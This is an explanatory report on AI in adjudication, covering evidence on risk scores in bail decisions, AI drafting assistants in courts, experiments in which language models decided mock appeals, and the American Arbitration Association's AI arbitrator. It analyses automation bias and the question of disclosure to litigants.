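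The savings may also be smaller than they look. Diamond and colleagues point out that higher bail keeps more people in jail before trial, which costs the public money that a court's own budget doesn't show. Similarly, an agency that counts only minutes per case will miss the cost of appeals against bad decisions.

An agency can check for this mechanism using its staff records. If the number of cases per official stays the same after the AI arrives, the agency has not used the saved time to handle more cases. If the number rises, the agency can give some randomly chosen officials a lower target and plant known errors in a few practice files. The pressure would be harmless if both groups caught the same share of the errors and made similar decisions.

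### Where the comparison breaks down

A video hearing still has a judge who is answerable for the decision and can adjust to the medium, for example by asking a witness to repeat an answer or ordering a hearing in person. Judges can also learn to rely less on what they see. Since 2006, training for new immigration judges has put more emphasis on the content of testimony and less on body language. Eagly suggests this may help explain why immigration judges granted similar shares of applications by video and in person. But judges don't always adjust. Bail in Chicago was still high at the end of 2007, more than eight years after the switch to video.

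AI may change who weighs the evidence. Risk scores have done little to change this so far. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. When AI makes the decision itself, its decision stands unless a person intervenes.

Video studies compare a judge on a link with a judge in the room, but an AI system, which has no physical presence, may replace something quite different. If an official already decided from the papers alone, as the Parole Board did in Brockie's case, a model that reads the same papers removes no personal contact, but a model that replaces an interview removes a great deal.

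A model that works from text may be fairer in some respects than a judge watching a screen, because the sight of a prison jumpsuit or a cell wall can't influence it. But the file may still contain a name, an address and a note that the person needed an interpreter, and these details can bias the model's output.

Scale is a more serious difference. In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Peluso Lopes (2025) argues that human and artificial bias are not equally problematic, because errors in AI are hard to detect and AI systems can magnify them in a way that human judges cannot. Suppose 20 officials each decide 500 asylum claims a year, and one of them regularly misreads dates in the Iranian calendar. That mistake can affect up to 500 claims. If all 20 rely on a system that makes the same mistake, it can affect all 10,000.

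However, a model is much easier to test than a judge. A researcher can change one detail in a case file, such as the applicant's nationality, and run both versions. Because language models can give different answers to the same question, the researcher would run each version many times and compare the averages. No judge can decide the same case twice without remembering it. Nobody could have rerun Chicago's 1999 bail hearings without the cameras, so Diamond and colleagues had to infer the effect from 17 years of records. Testing a model with altered files can show that it reacts to a glitch or a name, but not that a person gave up before there was a file or that an official had no time to read it.

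### Do findings about people apply to machines?

Someone could accept all the video studies and still deny that they have any bearing on AI. Walsh points out in *The dangers of digital* that a remote hearing changes only how the evidence is transmitted, and the judge still analyses it. He calls AI "a very different creature". On this view, the studies are about how people react to screens. Judges misread an averted gaze, and viewers find a frozen face eerie. Software has neither reaction, so we can learn nothing about it from these studies.

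The objection rules out most of the evidence on credibility and nearly all of the evidence on glitches, at least for a model that works from text. But two of the mechanisms don't depend on who decides. A detainee who never applies to stay will be deported whether the decision comes from a judge on a screen, a judge in the room or a machine. An agency that wants more cases closed each day can put the same pressure on officials who check AI drafts as on judges who hear cases by video. The fall in enrolment in Indiana supports this reply, because it happened without video or a judge.

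The reply also has a limit. People may withdraw because of practical obstacles, such as having to post a form from a detention centre, and these have the same effect whether a judge or a machine decides. But Eagly's interviewees thought that detainees also gave up because video seemed unfair to them. Whether people give up for that reason depends on what they think of the decider, and they may think better or worse of a machine than of a judge on a screen.

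The table grades how strongly the video evidence supports expecting each mechanism when AI is used in a case. The grades are judgements and don't predict the size of an effect.

| Mechanism | Transfer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced participation | Strong | It does not depend on who decides, and it occurred in Indiana without video |
| Loss or distortion of information | Partial | Both technologies can damage the record, but they cause different errors |
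| Pressure for speed and volume | Partial | Agencies adopt both to save time, but no video study isolates the effect |
| Distance | Weak | The best evidence is about how people react to faces |

Agencies will plainly feel pressure, but its grade is lower because nobody has measured how much it changed decisions in video hearings, so there is no known effect to apply to AI. Participation gets a strong grade, even though the direction of the effect could reverse, because both the losses in Indiana and the gains in traffic courts came from changing how people reach the decision-maker.

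The grades also depend on the AI's role, and they matter most when a system replaces a person whom claimants used to meet. If a defendant stands in court beside a prepared lawyer and the judge receives a risk score, participation may not change at all. The effect then depends mainly on how the judge uses the score, and research on video provides almost no evidence about that.

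## How do judges decide when an AI advises them?

A judge can follow a risk score, ignore it, or follow it only for some defendants. In two randomised trials at the bail stage in the United States, judges' decisions matched the score's recommendation in about six more cases out of every hundred when they saw the score. Showing judges the score reduced the overall use of cash bail in one place and left it unchanged in the other. Newer AI assistants that summarise cases and draft rulings are harder to ignore, and researchers know much less about how judges use them.

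### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges when they first decide on bail. Its inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history. They do not include race or gender (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). The PSA gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime.

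The scoring tool is much simpler than most of what people now call AI. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its developers seem to have estimated the weights with logistic regression and then rounded them to whole numbers, so a clerk can add up the points by hand.

Take the man arrested for burglary whose record includes someone else's conviction. Suppose he is 21, has one conviction for a misdemeanour and missed a court date last year. The conviction that isn't his is for a felony and led to a prison sentence. Under the PSA's published scoring rules, his points for the risk of a new arrest are:

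| Item | His real record | Record with the wrong conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 0 | 1 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 0 | 2 |
| Total, out of 13 | 4 | 7 |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3 | 5 |

His score for missing court is 4 either way, because that scale counts only whether he has any conviction at all.

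The points are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction uses its own framework to turn scores into a recommendation. If this county recommends cash bail for anyone who scores 5 or more for risk of a new arrest, the error in the man's conviction record changes the recommendation from release to cash bail. The judge's printout lists the nine inputs and the events behind them, so a lawyer who has talked to the man could spot the mistake, though the judge alone probably could not.

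### How much could better predictions help?

Scores like the PSA predict moderately well. Researchers often measure their accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. For missed court dates, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who attended. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial scores that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so the scores put a pair of people in the right order about two times out of three.

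The best-known argument that machines could do better than judges rests on a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and estimated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. They found that it could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. They estimated that it could have done this while also reducing racial disparities.

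Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the behaviour of those people shows what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would probably have done. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what they would have done.

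Judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. A second model, trained only to predict the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

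The simulation assumes that the algorithm's decision is final. A judge who receives the same prediction as advice can still release or jail any defendant, so any gains depend on when she follows it.

### What judges did with the scores

The first field studies found small effects. Megan Stevenson (2018) studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. Judges changed their practice at first and released slightly more people, but gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright (2019) examined the same reform in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. The law made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores, and judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

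Virginia introduced a score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges there often departed from its recommendations, and that Black defendants received longer sentences as a result. They estimate that if judges had followed the score strictly, imprisonment would have fallen and reoffending would have risen slightly. The score also influenced judges less over time.

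Other studies look more favourable. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 of them and found that the odds of incarceration with risk assessment were 0.63 times the odds without it. That would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason to doubt the finding than the size of the reduction.

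Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings in which the judge received the PSA, and defendants did not know whether the judge had seen it. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. There the judge made the first decision online, from a file, without a hearing. The file held the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history the judge looked up and, in about half the cases, the PSA.

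| | Dane County without PSA | Dane County with PSA | Utah without PSA | Utah with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% | about 42% | about 48% |
| Judge ordered release without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation made judges in Dane County only 5.6 percentage points more likely to decide in line with it, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges followed the PSA 70% of the time, but that figure overstates its influence because decisions also matched the recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge did not see it.

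In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail more often with the score than without it when the PSA recommended cash bail (52% of cases versus 43%), and less often when the PSA recommended release (11% versus 15%). These changes cancelled out, so anyone who looked only at the overall rate of cash bail would conclude that the score had no effect, although it had probably changed who had to pay.

In Utah, the PSA recommended release for about two thirds of people, while judges working without it released 18.3%. Almost every move towards the recommendation was therefore a move towards release. Judges who had the PSA released 23.6%. This is a raw comparison, but the groups were large and randomly assigned, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

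Judges' agreement with the score rose by about six points in both places, even though Utah's judges had only a file. This doesn't support the idea that judges defer more to a score when they never see or hear the defendant, but the evidence is weak because courts in the two places differ in many other ways.

### Did the advice make decisions more accurate?

The Dane County researchers also asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the PSA. They counted it as a mistake to release someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or to impose cash bail on someone who would have done neither if released. The second kind of mistake can't be observed directly, because nobody knows what the person would have done, but randomisation let the researchers compare cases with and without the PSA.

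Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who stay out of trouble and 150 who are arrested again. With the score, the judge releases 620 and 130. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so with the score the judge must have imposed cash bail on about 20 fewer of them, and on about 20 more of the people who would have been arrested again. That makes about 40 fewer mistakes, though the total number of mistakes in either group remains unknown.

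In the real trial, the judge made mistakes about as often with the PSA as without it. Since the PSA did change some decisions, it seems to have made about as many worse as it made better.

One reason may be that the advice was no better than the judge's own decisions. Following the PSA alone would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime, largely because it would have meant imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble. This is partly due to the county's framework, which recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge without the score imposed it in 25%. A less strict framework using the same scores might have done better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a language model would have done worse than the judge, though models have improved greatly since that 2024 paper.

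### Why an accurate score can leave decisions unchanged

The Utah data show that the PSA can separate people by risk. Among people whom judges released without seeing a score, 9.8% of those the PSA would have recommended releasing had a new arrest within two years, compared with 17.4% of those it would not have.

But a judge needs to know more than how risky someone is. She also needs to know whether cash bail would help. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups:

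- Safe: no new arrest, with or without cash bail.
- Preventable: a new arrest only if the judge does not impose cash bail.
- Backlash: a new arrest only if the judge does impose it, perhaps because the person loses a job while in jail.
- Hopeless (the researchers' word): a new arrest either way.

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again without cash bail. High scores therefore go both to "preventable" defendants, who would avoid a new arrest if given cash bail, and to "hopeless" ones, who would be arrested again either way. "Backlash" defendants get low scores, but cash bail would lead to a new arrest. A judge who ignores a high score may think cash bail won't prevent a new arrest. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would compare the results of different decisions and include the harm of jailing people unnecessarily. They have set out how to evaluate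 decisions this way but have not built such a score for courts.

Judges may also know something that the score leaves out. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than an algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. We therefore can't tell from the number of overrides alone whether judges are correcting the algorithm's mistakes or making new ones.

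Overrides can also lead to unfair outcomes when the score itself is neutral. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants have the same records and the score recommends release for all of them. If judges follow it for 80 of the white defendants and 70 of the Black defendants, the Black defendants fare worse despite having the same recommendation. An audit of the software would miss this disparity. Albright's results from Kentucky and the longer sentences in Virginia fit this pattern.

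### Can a warning about bias make decisions fairer?

If people add their own bias to an AI's advice, a display that makes them think about bias might help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 non-experts recruited online, who decided whether to grant parole. Each participant worked alone in one part of the experiment, with an AI's recommendations in another, and with recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias in a third.

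The profiles used a well-known set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The researchers copied each criminal history so that it appeared equally often for men and women and for Black and white candidates. Any difference in how participants treated these groups therefore had to come from the participants or the AI, not the records.

Participants were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity, and performed better at the task, when they had the recommendations and the chart than when they decided alone. But their decisions were only marginally fairer with both than with the recommendations alone, so much of the improvement may have come from the recommendations. The researchers had deliberately balanced these recommendations, and those from a real system might be less balanced.

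A random number generator produced the bias figures in the charts, so they did not measure any AI's bias. The researchers labelled them as high or low using a cut-off that they first set at 20% and then adjusted. Using random figures was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the display, but it also means people may respond to a bias warning whether or not it is true. A court that used such a warning would have to make sure the figure was right.

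Other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. Daish and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but did not make their decisions more accurate. Parole boards also have training, long files and often a hearing, so a small online experiment gives only a first indication of how a chart would affect their decisions.

### Assistants that research and draft

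Language models can give judges written advice as well as numbers. Two large California courts, in Los Angeles and Riverside counties, are testing an assistant from the company Learned Hand that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The news site CalMatters described the trial in May 2026 in a report that LAist republished as *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys mainly use the assistant to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A tentative ruling sets out what the judge expects to decide, and the parties can usually argue against it at the hearing. In Riverside, seven attorneys have access and use it mostly for research memos, but not for tentative rulings.

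Both courts are using the tool mainly in civil cases, but the Los Angeles contract, worth about $314,000, also allows the court to use it for criminal motions to exclude evidence and challenges by people already convicted. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, said the tool would stay in the civil division until the court's leaders were comfortable expanding its use. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the trial.

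The parties may never find out that a judge used the assistant. Both courts require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge who edits an AI draft or relies on an AI memo does not have to mention it. Neither court would tell CalMatters whether litigants knew about the tests. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said the court tests the assistant on motions judges have already decided, but the contract permits tests on live cases.

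The British government plans something similar for the Crown Court in England and Wales, which had a backlog of 80,200 cases at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly. In *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* (June 2026), it announced AI legal assistants for routine casework, including research and case analysis. Developers still have to build and test them in controlled conditions before any court uses them. In the announcement, the government does not commit to telling defendants when an assistant has worked on their case.

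Like the Home Office's asylum summaries, the planned assistants would affect what the decision-maker reads, including which precedents. Officials compare the assistants to digital paralegals and insist that AI will play no role in judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England* (2026), but this is true only in a narrow sense.

In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which allows AI to support judicial decisions. However, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, Scottish Legal News reports. A steering group must assess each new product or use before it can go ahead.

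Judges have already tested AI for summaries, transcripts, chronologies, redaction and document analysis. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have no access to the web.

The position statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's earlier *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which requires judges to read the underlying documents themselves, even when they have an AI summary. The guidance also advises them not to use AI for legal research they cannot check independently, or for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots do not reason convincingly. The government wants the Crown Court assistants to do research and case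 analysis, so these assistants will have to be much more reliable than public chatbots.

English judges don't generally have to tell the parties when they use AI either. The guidance treats it as preparatory work, which judges don't usually have to describe. The reasoning is that judges are personally responsible for their judgments, however they prepare them. This makes clear who is to blame for a mistake, but it doesn't help a litigant who would have checked the ruling more carefully if he had known the judge used AI.

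### Is a judge's signature an effective check?

All these rules rely on the judge to catch the machine's mistakes. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the research on risk scores should calm fears about this bias. They find no sign of over-reliance in it, because judges often overrode the scores and, in Virginia, paid less attention to them over time.

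The evidence is more reassuring about scores than about drafts. A judge can ignore a score without extra work, because she has to decide on bail anyway. If she rejects a draft ruling, somebody has to write a new one, while approving it takes seconds. A draft also gives reasons, so it can persuade her in a way that a number from 1 to 6 cannot. Even with scores, a judge could override many of them and still follow the ones that are wrong.

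The Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, worries about judges reading a draft before they form their own view. A Los Angeles judge who is not taking part in the test of the AI tool told KFI AM 640, in *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), that a draft becomes "your reference point" even if you don't adopt it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found it in professional judges. Hochman says that drafts by human clerks have the same effect, so courts have had this problem for a long time. It may be fair to judge AI drafts against clerks' drafts, but courts seldom measure how many mistakes judges catch in either.

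A false citation is much easier to catch than an omission, because anyone can look up the case and find that it does not exist. Birss has said that it would be "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for a false citation, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. Yet federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey have issued AI-drafted decisions with serious factual errors. If a draft leaves out a party's best argument, the judge will notice only if she knows the file. The English rule that judges must read the documents is therefore a better safeguard than the judge's signature, as long as judges have time to follow it.

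A judge's signature may also become less useful as the AI improves. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 rulings and gets 50 wrong. A judge who catches 30 of them signs 20 wrong rulings. A later version gets only 10 wrong, so the judge reads about 100 drafts for every bad one. If she becomes less careful and catches only two, she signs eight wrong rulings. The litigants are better off, but almost entirely because the software improved, and the judge is now hardly a safeguard.

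These numbers are invented. To replace them with real ones, a court would have to measure both how often the drafts are wrong and how often its judges notice. Counting the drafts that judges change is not enough, because a judge who changes nothing may be getting excellent drafts or may not be reading them.

The evidence from risk scores suggests that judges don't simply follow the scores, but it doesn't show that they reliably know when to disagree. When AI drafts a decision, the best protection is probably to have the judge read the main documents and note a provisional decision before she opens the draft. She would then have her own view to compare with the draft, and the court would have a record of how often she changed her mind after reading it. This extra step would take up some of the time the AI is meant to save.

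## What changes when an AI conducts or decides the case?

A judge who writes down her own decision before she opens an AI's draft has still decided the case herself. In other arrangements, the AI does more of the work. It can question the parties and build the record for a judge, decide the case from documents, or produce a decision that a human checks and signs. Each removes a different part of the hearing.

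### What remains of the hearing

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid bill. He says she agreed over the phone to the extra work, and she says she didn't.

If an AI questions both parties and passes the record to a judge, the homeowner can still tell her story, answer follow-up questions and correct misunderstandings. But she no longer talks to the person who decides. The AI's questions give her some idea of what to address, but the judge may care about something else. Letting the judge send back further questions restores part of that contact.

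If an AI decides a dispute between a homeowner and a builder from documents alone, both sides upload their contract, messages and statements, and nobody asks them questions. The homeowner still learns what the builder claims and can answer in writing, and she may get reasons for the result. This is enough if the contract settles the dispute, but it works badly if the outcome depends on what was said in a phone call that left no record.

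If a human approves the AI's draft, someone is responsible for the result and can correct it. But if that person reads only the draft, they know the homeowner's case only from the AI's summary.

### No hearing, or no human judge?

A tribunal can drop the oral hearing but keep a human decision-maker, as British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal usually does. It handles small claims of up to C$5,000 and many condominium disputes. People can start with a free online questionnaire that provides legal information. If they file a claim and can't settle it, a human tribunal member decides it. The member may hold a hearing by telephone or video but usually decides from written submissions, sometimes even when the two sides give conflicting accounts.

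A tribunal member decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) without an oral hearing. A passenger whose grandmother had died bought plane tickets after the airline's chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim the bereavement discount later. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the member awarded about C$650 in damages. An oral hearing would probably have added little, because the screenshot already showed what the chatbot had said.

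German tax offices have made both changes. Since 2017, Germany's Fiscal Code has allowed them to issue a tax assessment entirely by computer if nothing in the case calls for an official. The software calculates the tax by fixed rules, so this is ordinary automation, not AI in the current sense. If a taxpayer explains an unusual situation in the return's free-text field, an official has to deal with the case. The field preserves a small part of what a hearing offers, because it lets people raise something the form's designers didn't anticipate, though only if they know what the field is for.

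| | With an oral hearing | Usually without one |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides | Ordinary trial | British Columbia's tribunal |
| A machine decides | AI judge in a video hearing (hypothetical) | Automatic tax assessment in Germany |

The fair comparison for an AI that decides small claims from documents is with tribunal members working from the same submissions. Comparing it with a courtroom trial would mix the effect of replacing the human decision-maker with the effect of removing the hearing, and the AI could be blamed for harm that came from the missing hearing.

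### A war-crimes appeal

Tax software applies fixed rules to numbers, but language models can also work on cases that depend on legal argument. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested this with an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 American federal judges to decide in an experiment (2016) and later to 91 law students (2024).

Spamann and Klöhn based their experiment on the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who supplied forces that committed war crimes in Bosnia. The legal question was whether a person who aids war crimes must have directed the help specifically at those crimes. Some participants received a precedent that did not require this, which favored upholding the conviction, while others received one that did, which favored reversing it. The researchers also varied the description of the defendant. In one version he regretted the violence and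 worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His later attitude should not affect the legal question, although a judge could perhaps treat remorse as evidence of what he had intended.

Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The model received the agreed facts and both sides' briefs in full. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so it worked from summaries that it had made itself. The shares of decisions upholding the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report, were:

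| Precedent pointed to | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant far more often than that of the sympathetic one. The defendant's character did not significantly affect GPT-4o's decisions, but the precedent did. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent supported it and in 76% when the precedent opposed it. Posner and Saran call this formalism, which means applying the law and disregarding everything else. The students decided much as GPT-4o did.

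GPT-4o's formalism had limits. It upheld three out of four convictions even when the precedent favored reversal, perhaps because most real appeals fail and its training text reflects that. The students followed the precedent more closely. The precedent was only persuasive, so a judge could depart from it without breaking any rule.

The evidence about the judges is limited because there were only 31 of them in four groups, an average of fewer than eight per group. Nearly all of the sympathy effect comes from the 40% in the top row. Sympathy probably did influence these judges, but this experiment can't show by how much.

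The model was not fully consistent either. When Posner and Saran repeated the 100 runs later with the same settings, 24 of them produced a different outcome. A court that used such a system would have to decide in advance which run would count, or run it many times and use the majority outcome.

Not all other models ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran ran four newer models, which could take the full documents, at two settings each. Three of the eight sets of runs favoured the sympathetic defendant and one favoured the unsympathetic one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries had left out the details that create sympathy, but this is doubtful because those details were in the facts and briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Because results differed between models, a court would have to test the exact model it planned to use.

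### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. It uses a more ordinary case than a war-crimes appeal. A woman is badly injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her all of it, while Kansas law would cap the award at $250,000. The judge has to choose which state's law applies.

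Half the versions placed the judge in Wyoming, where a firm rule required judges to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others placed the judge in South Dakota, where a looser standard required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived. The versions also differed in where the accident happened and whether the injured woman or the driver was more sympathetic.

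GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also chose it in all of its runs. The judges chose it 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, chose it 50% of the time. Sympathy for one side had no significant effect on the judges or on any model.

The newest models in the two studies date from 2025, and models have improved considerably since then, so difficulty applying a stated rule to a clear file is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using them. But both experiments gave the models a finished record, with the facts settled and both sides' arguments written out. They did not test whether an AI could question the homeowner and the builder well enough to find out what they said on the telephone.

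### Greater fidelity to law, or a loss of judgment?

On one reading, the models did what judges promise to do. Two people with the same case should get the same result, whether or not they are likeable. If a legislature has capped damages, a judge who dislikes the cap has no authority to ignore it. The judges in the war-crimes experiment also never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and a defendant can't challenge an influence that the judges don't disclose.

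The other reading comes from legal realism, which holds that judges also weigh morality, policy and consequences, whatever they write in their opinions. Many realists think the law depends on this, because general rules produce absurd or cruel results in some cases, and judges who soften them keep the law tolerable. The cap would have cost the injured woman $500,000. Judges applied Kansas law, and with it the cap, in 31% of cases, compared with an expected 46%. Posner and Saran suspect that many of them were trying to do justice.

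Some of those judges may have followed the law. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to consider, including where the injury happened, so a judge who gave most weight to the accident's location could have been right. If so, 52% understates how well the judges did. Their record partly fits this explanation, since they chose the expected law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard, averaged across the versions.

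But discretion can't explain everything. When Wyoming's rule clearly required the cap and the injured woman was the sympathetic party, only a third of the judges applied it. The group was small, but the judges who didn't apply the cap either misread a simple rule or avoided it.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o must have been the worse judge because it decided like the students, and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals. This doesn't follow, because students may be worse at most of a judge's work and still be right to ignore a war-crimes defendant's charm. In their later article, they leave open whether models are becoming better or worse judges than humans.

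The two experiments probably deserve different answers. The law seems to gain nothing when a general's conviction depends on how he behaved after the war. Reluctance to apply a harsh cap is easier to defend, and judges have sometimes acted on it openly. According to Posner and Saran, the supreme courts of 14 American states have struck down caps on this kind of damages. Kansas's court did so in 2019, shortly after the experiment with the judges. A judge who instead quietly chooses Nebraska law helps one person but leaves the cap in place for everyone else.

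A court that let a strictly formalist AI decide cases would need another way for people to argue that a rule itself is unjust. Disagreements among human judges help show where the law is unclear. If one model decided every case, many of those disagreements would disappear, even where more than one answer was reasonable.

### The AI arbitrator

The best-documented system in actual use is the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which combines a document-only procedure with human approval. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". A case then runs as follows:

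1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that.
2. The claimant, the respondent and then the claimant again send in arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each submission.
3. The AI summarises the claims, the evidence and the law, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them.
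4. The AI sets out the key issues and analyses them, and a human arbitrator can edit its work or give it feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs and issues the award.

The parties have a better chance to correct the AI's view of their case than they would with many human judges, who seldom show anyone their notes. But the parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft, as the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page explains. They can't tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote the decision or changed nothing. After she issues the award, they can ask her to correct slips and miscalculations, but she cannot reconsider the decision.

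The AI also chooses a human arbitrator from the association's list to check its work. A party can object to the choice for bias or lack of diligence. The association should still make sure the selection doesn't come to favour arbitrators who rarely change a draft.

Critics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the AI's drafts. A supporter writing in the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* replies that arbitrators will be especially vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of the first few cases, but it gives no reason to expect the same care after a thousand cases.

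The system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm note. The association advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but those figures are hard to assess without a public record of completed cases. The association has also said that the system cuts a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. That would be a 40–50% reduction in time, about twice the advertised one.

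If both sides use all the time the rules allow, they take 40 business days, or eight weeks, to agree to the procedure and send in three submissions before the AI drafts anything. A case can finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties file early. This suggests that most of the wait is for people to assemble their documents, so faster drafting would save little time.

Two construction companies that choose the AI arbitrator know that an AI will decide their case, and their consent makes this arrangement easier to defend than secret use of AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a decision in Canada set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance without an obvious error in the award.

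### The right to a public hearing

Arbitration is private by agreement, and the association keeps its cases confidential, but courts have a duty to be open. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles everyone to a "fair and public hearing" by a competent, independent and impartial tribunal in criminal cases and civil suits. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that trials should in principle be oral and public, and that the judgment should be public too, including its main findings, evidence and legal reasoning.

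Salmon, in *Locking the court doors?*, applies this to two imagined AI judges. In one case the parties upload documents to a portal, and an AI decides unseen. Salmon argues that this infringes the right. In the other, the parties, their lawyers and members of the public join a video hearing before a simulated judge, which questions nobody in secret and gives reasons for its decision. Salmon thinks this would effectively preserve the right. (Neither exists in Estonia, despite a popular story. Its Ministry of Justice has denied reports that it was developing an AI judge for claims under €7,000.)

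An AI hearing open to observers would pass much of the test, because they could see whether both sides had a proper chance to speak, whether the AI misunderstood a witness and whether the decision matched the evidence. As with a human judge, they couldn't watch the AI reach its conclusion.

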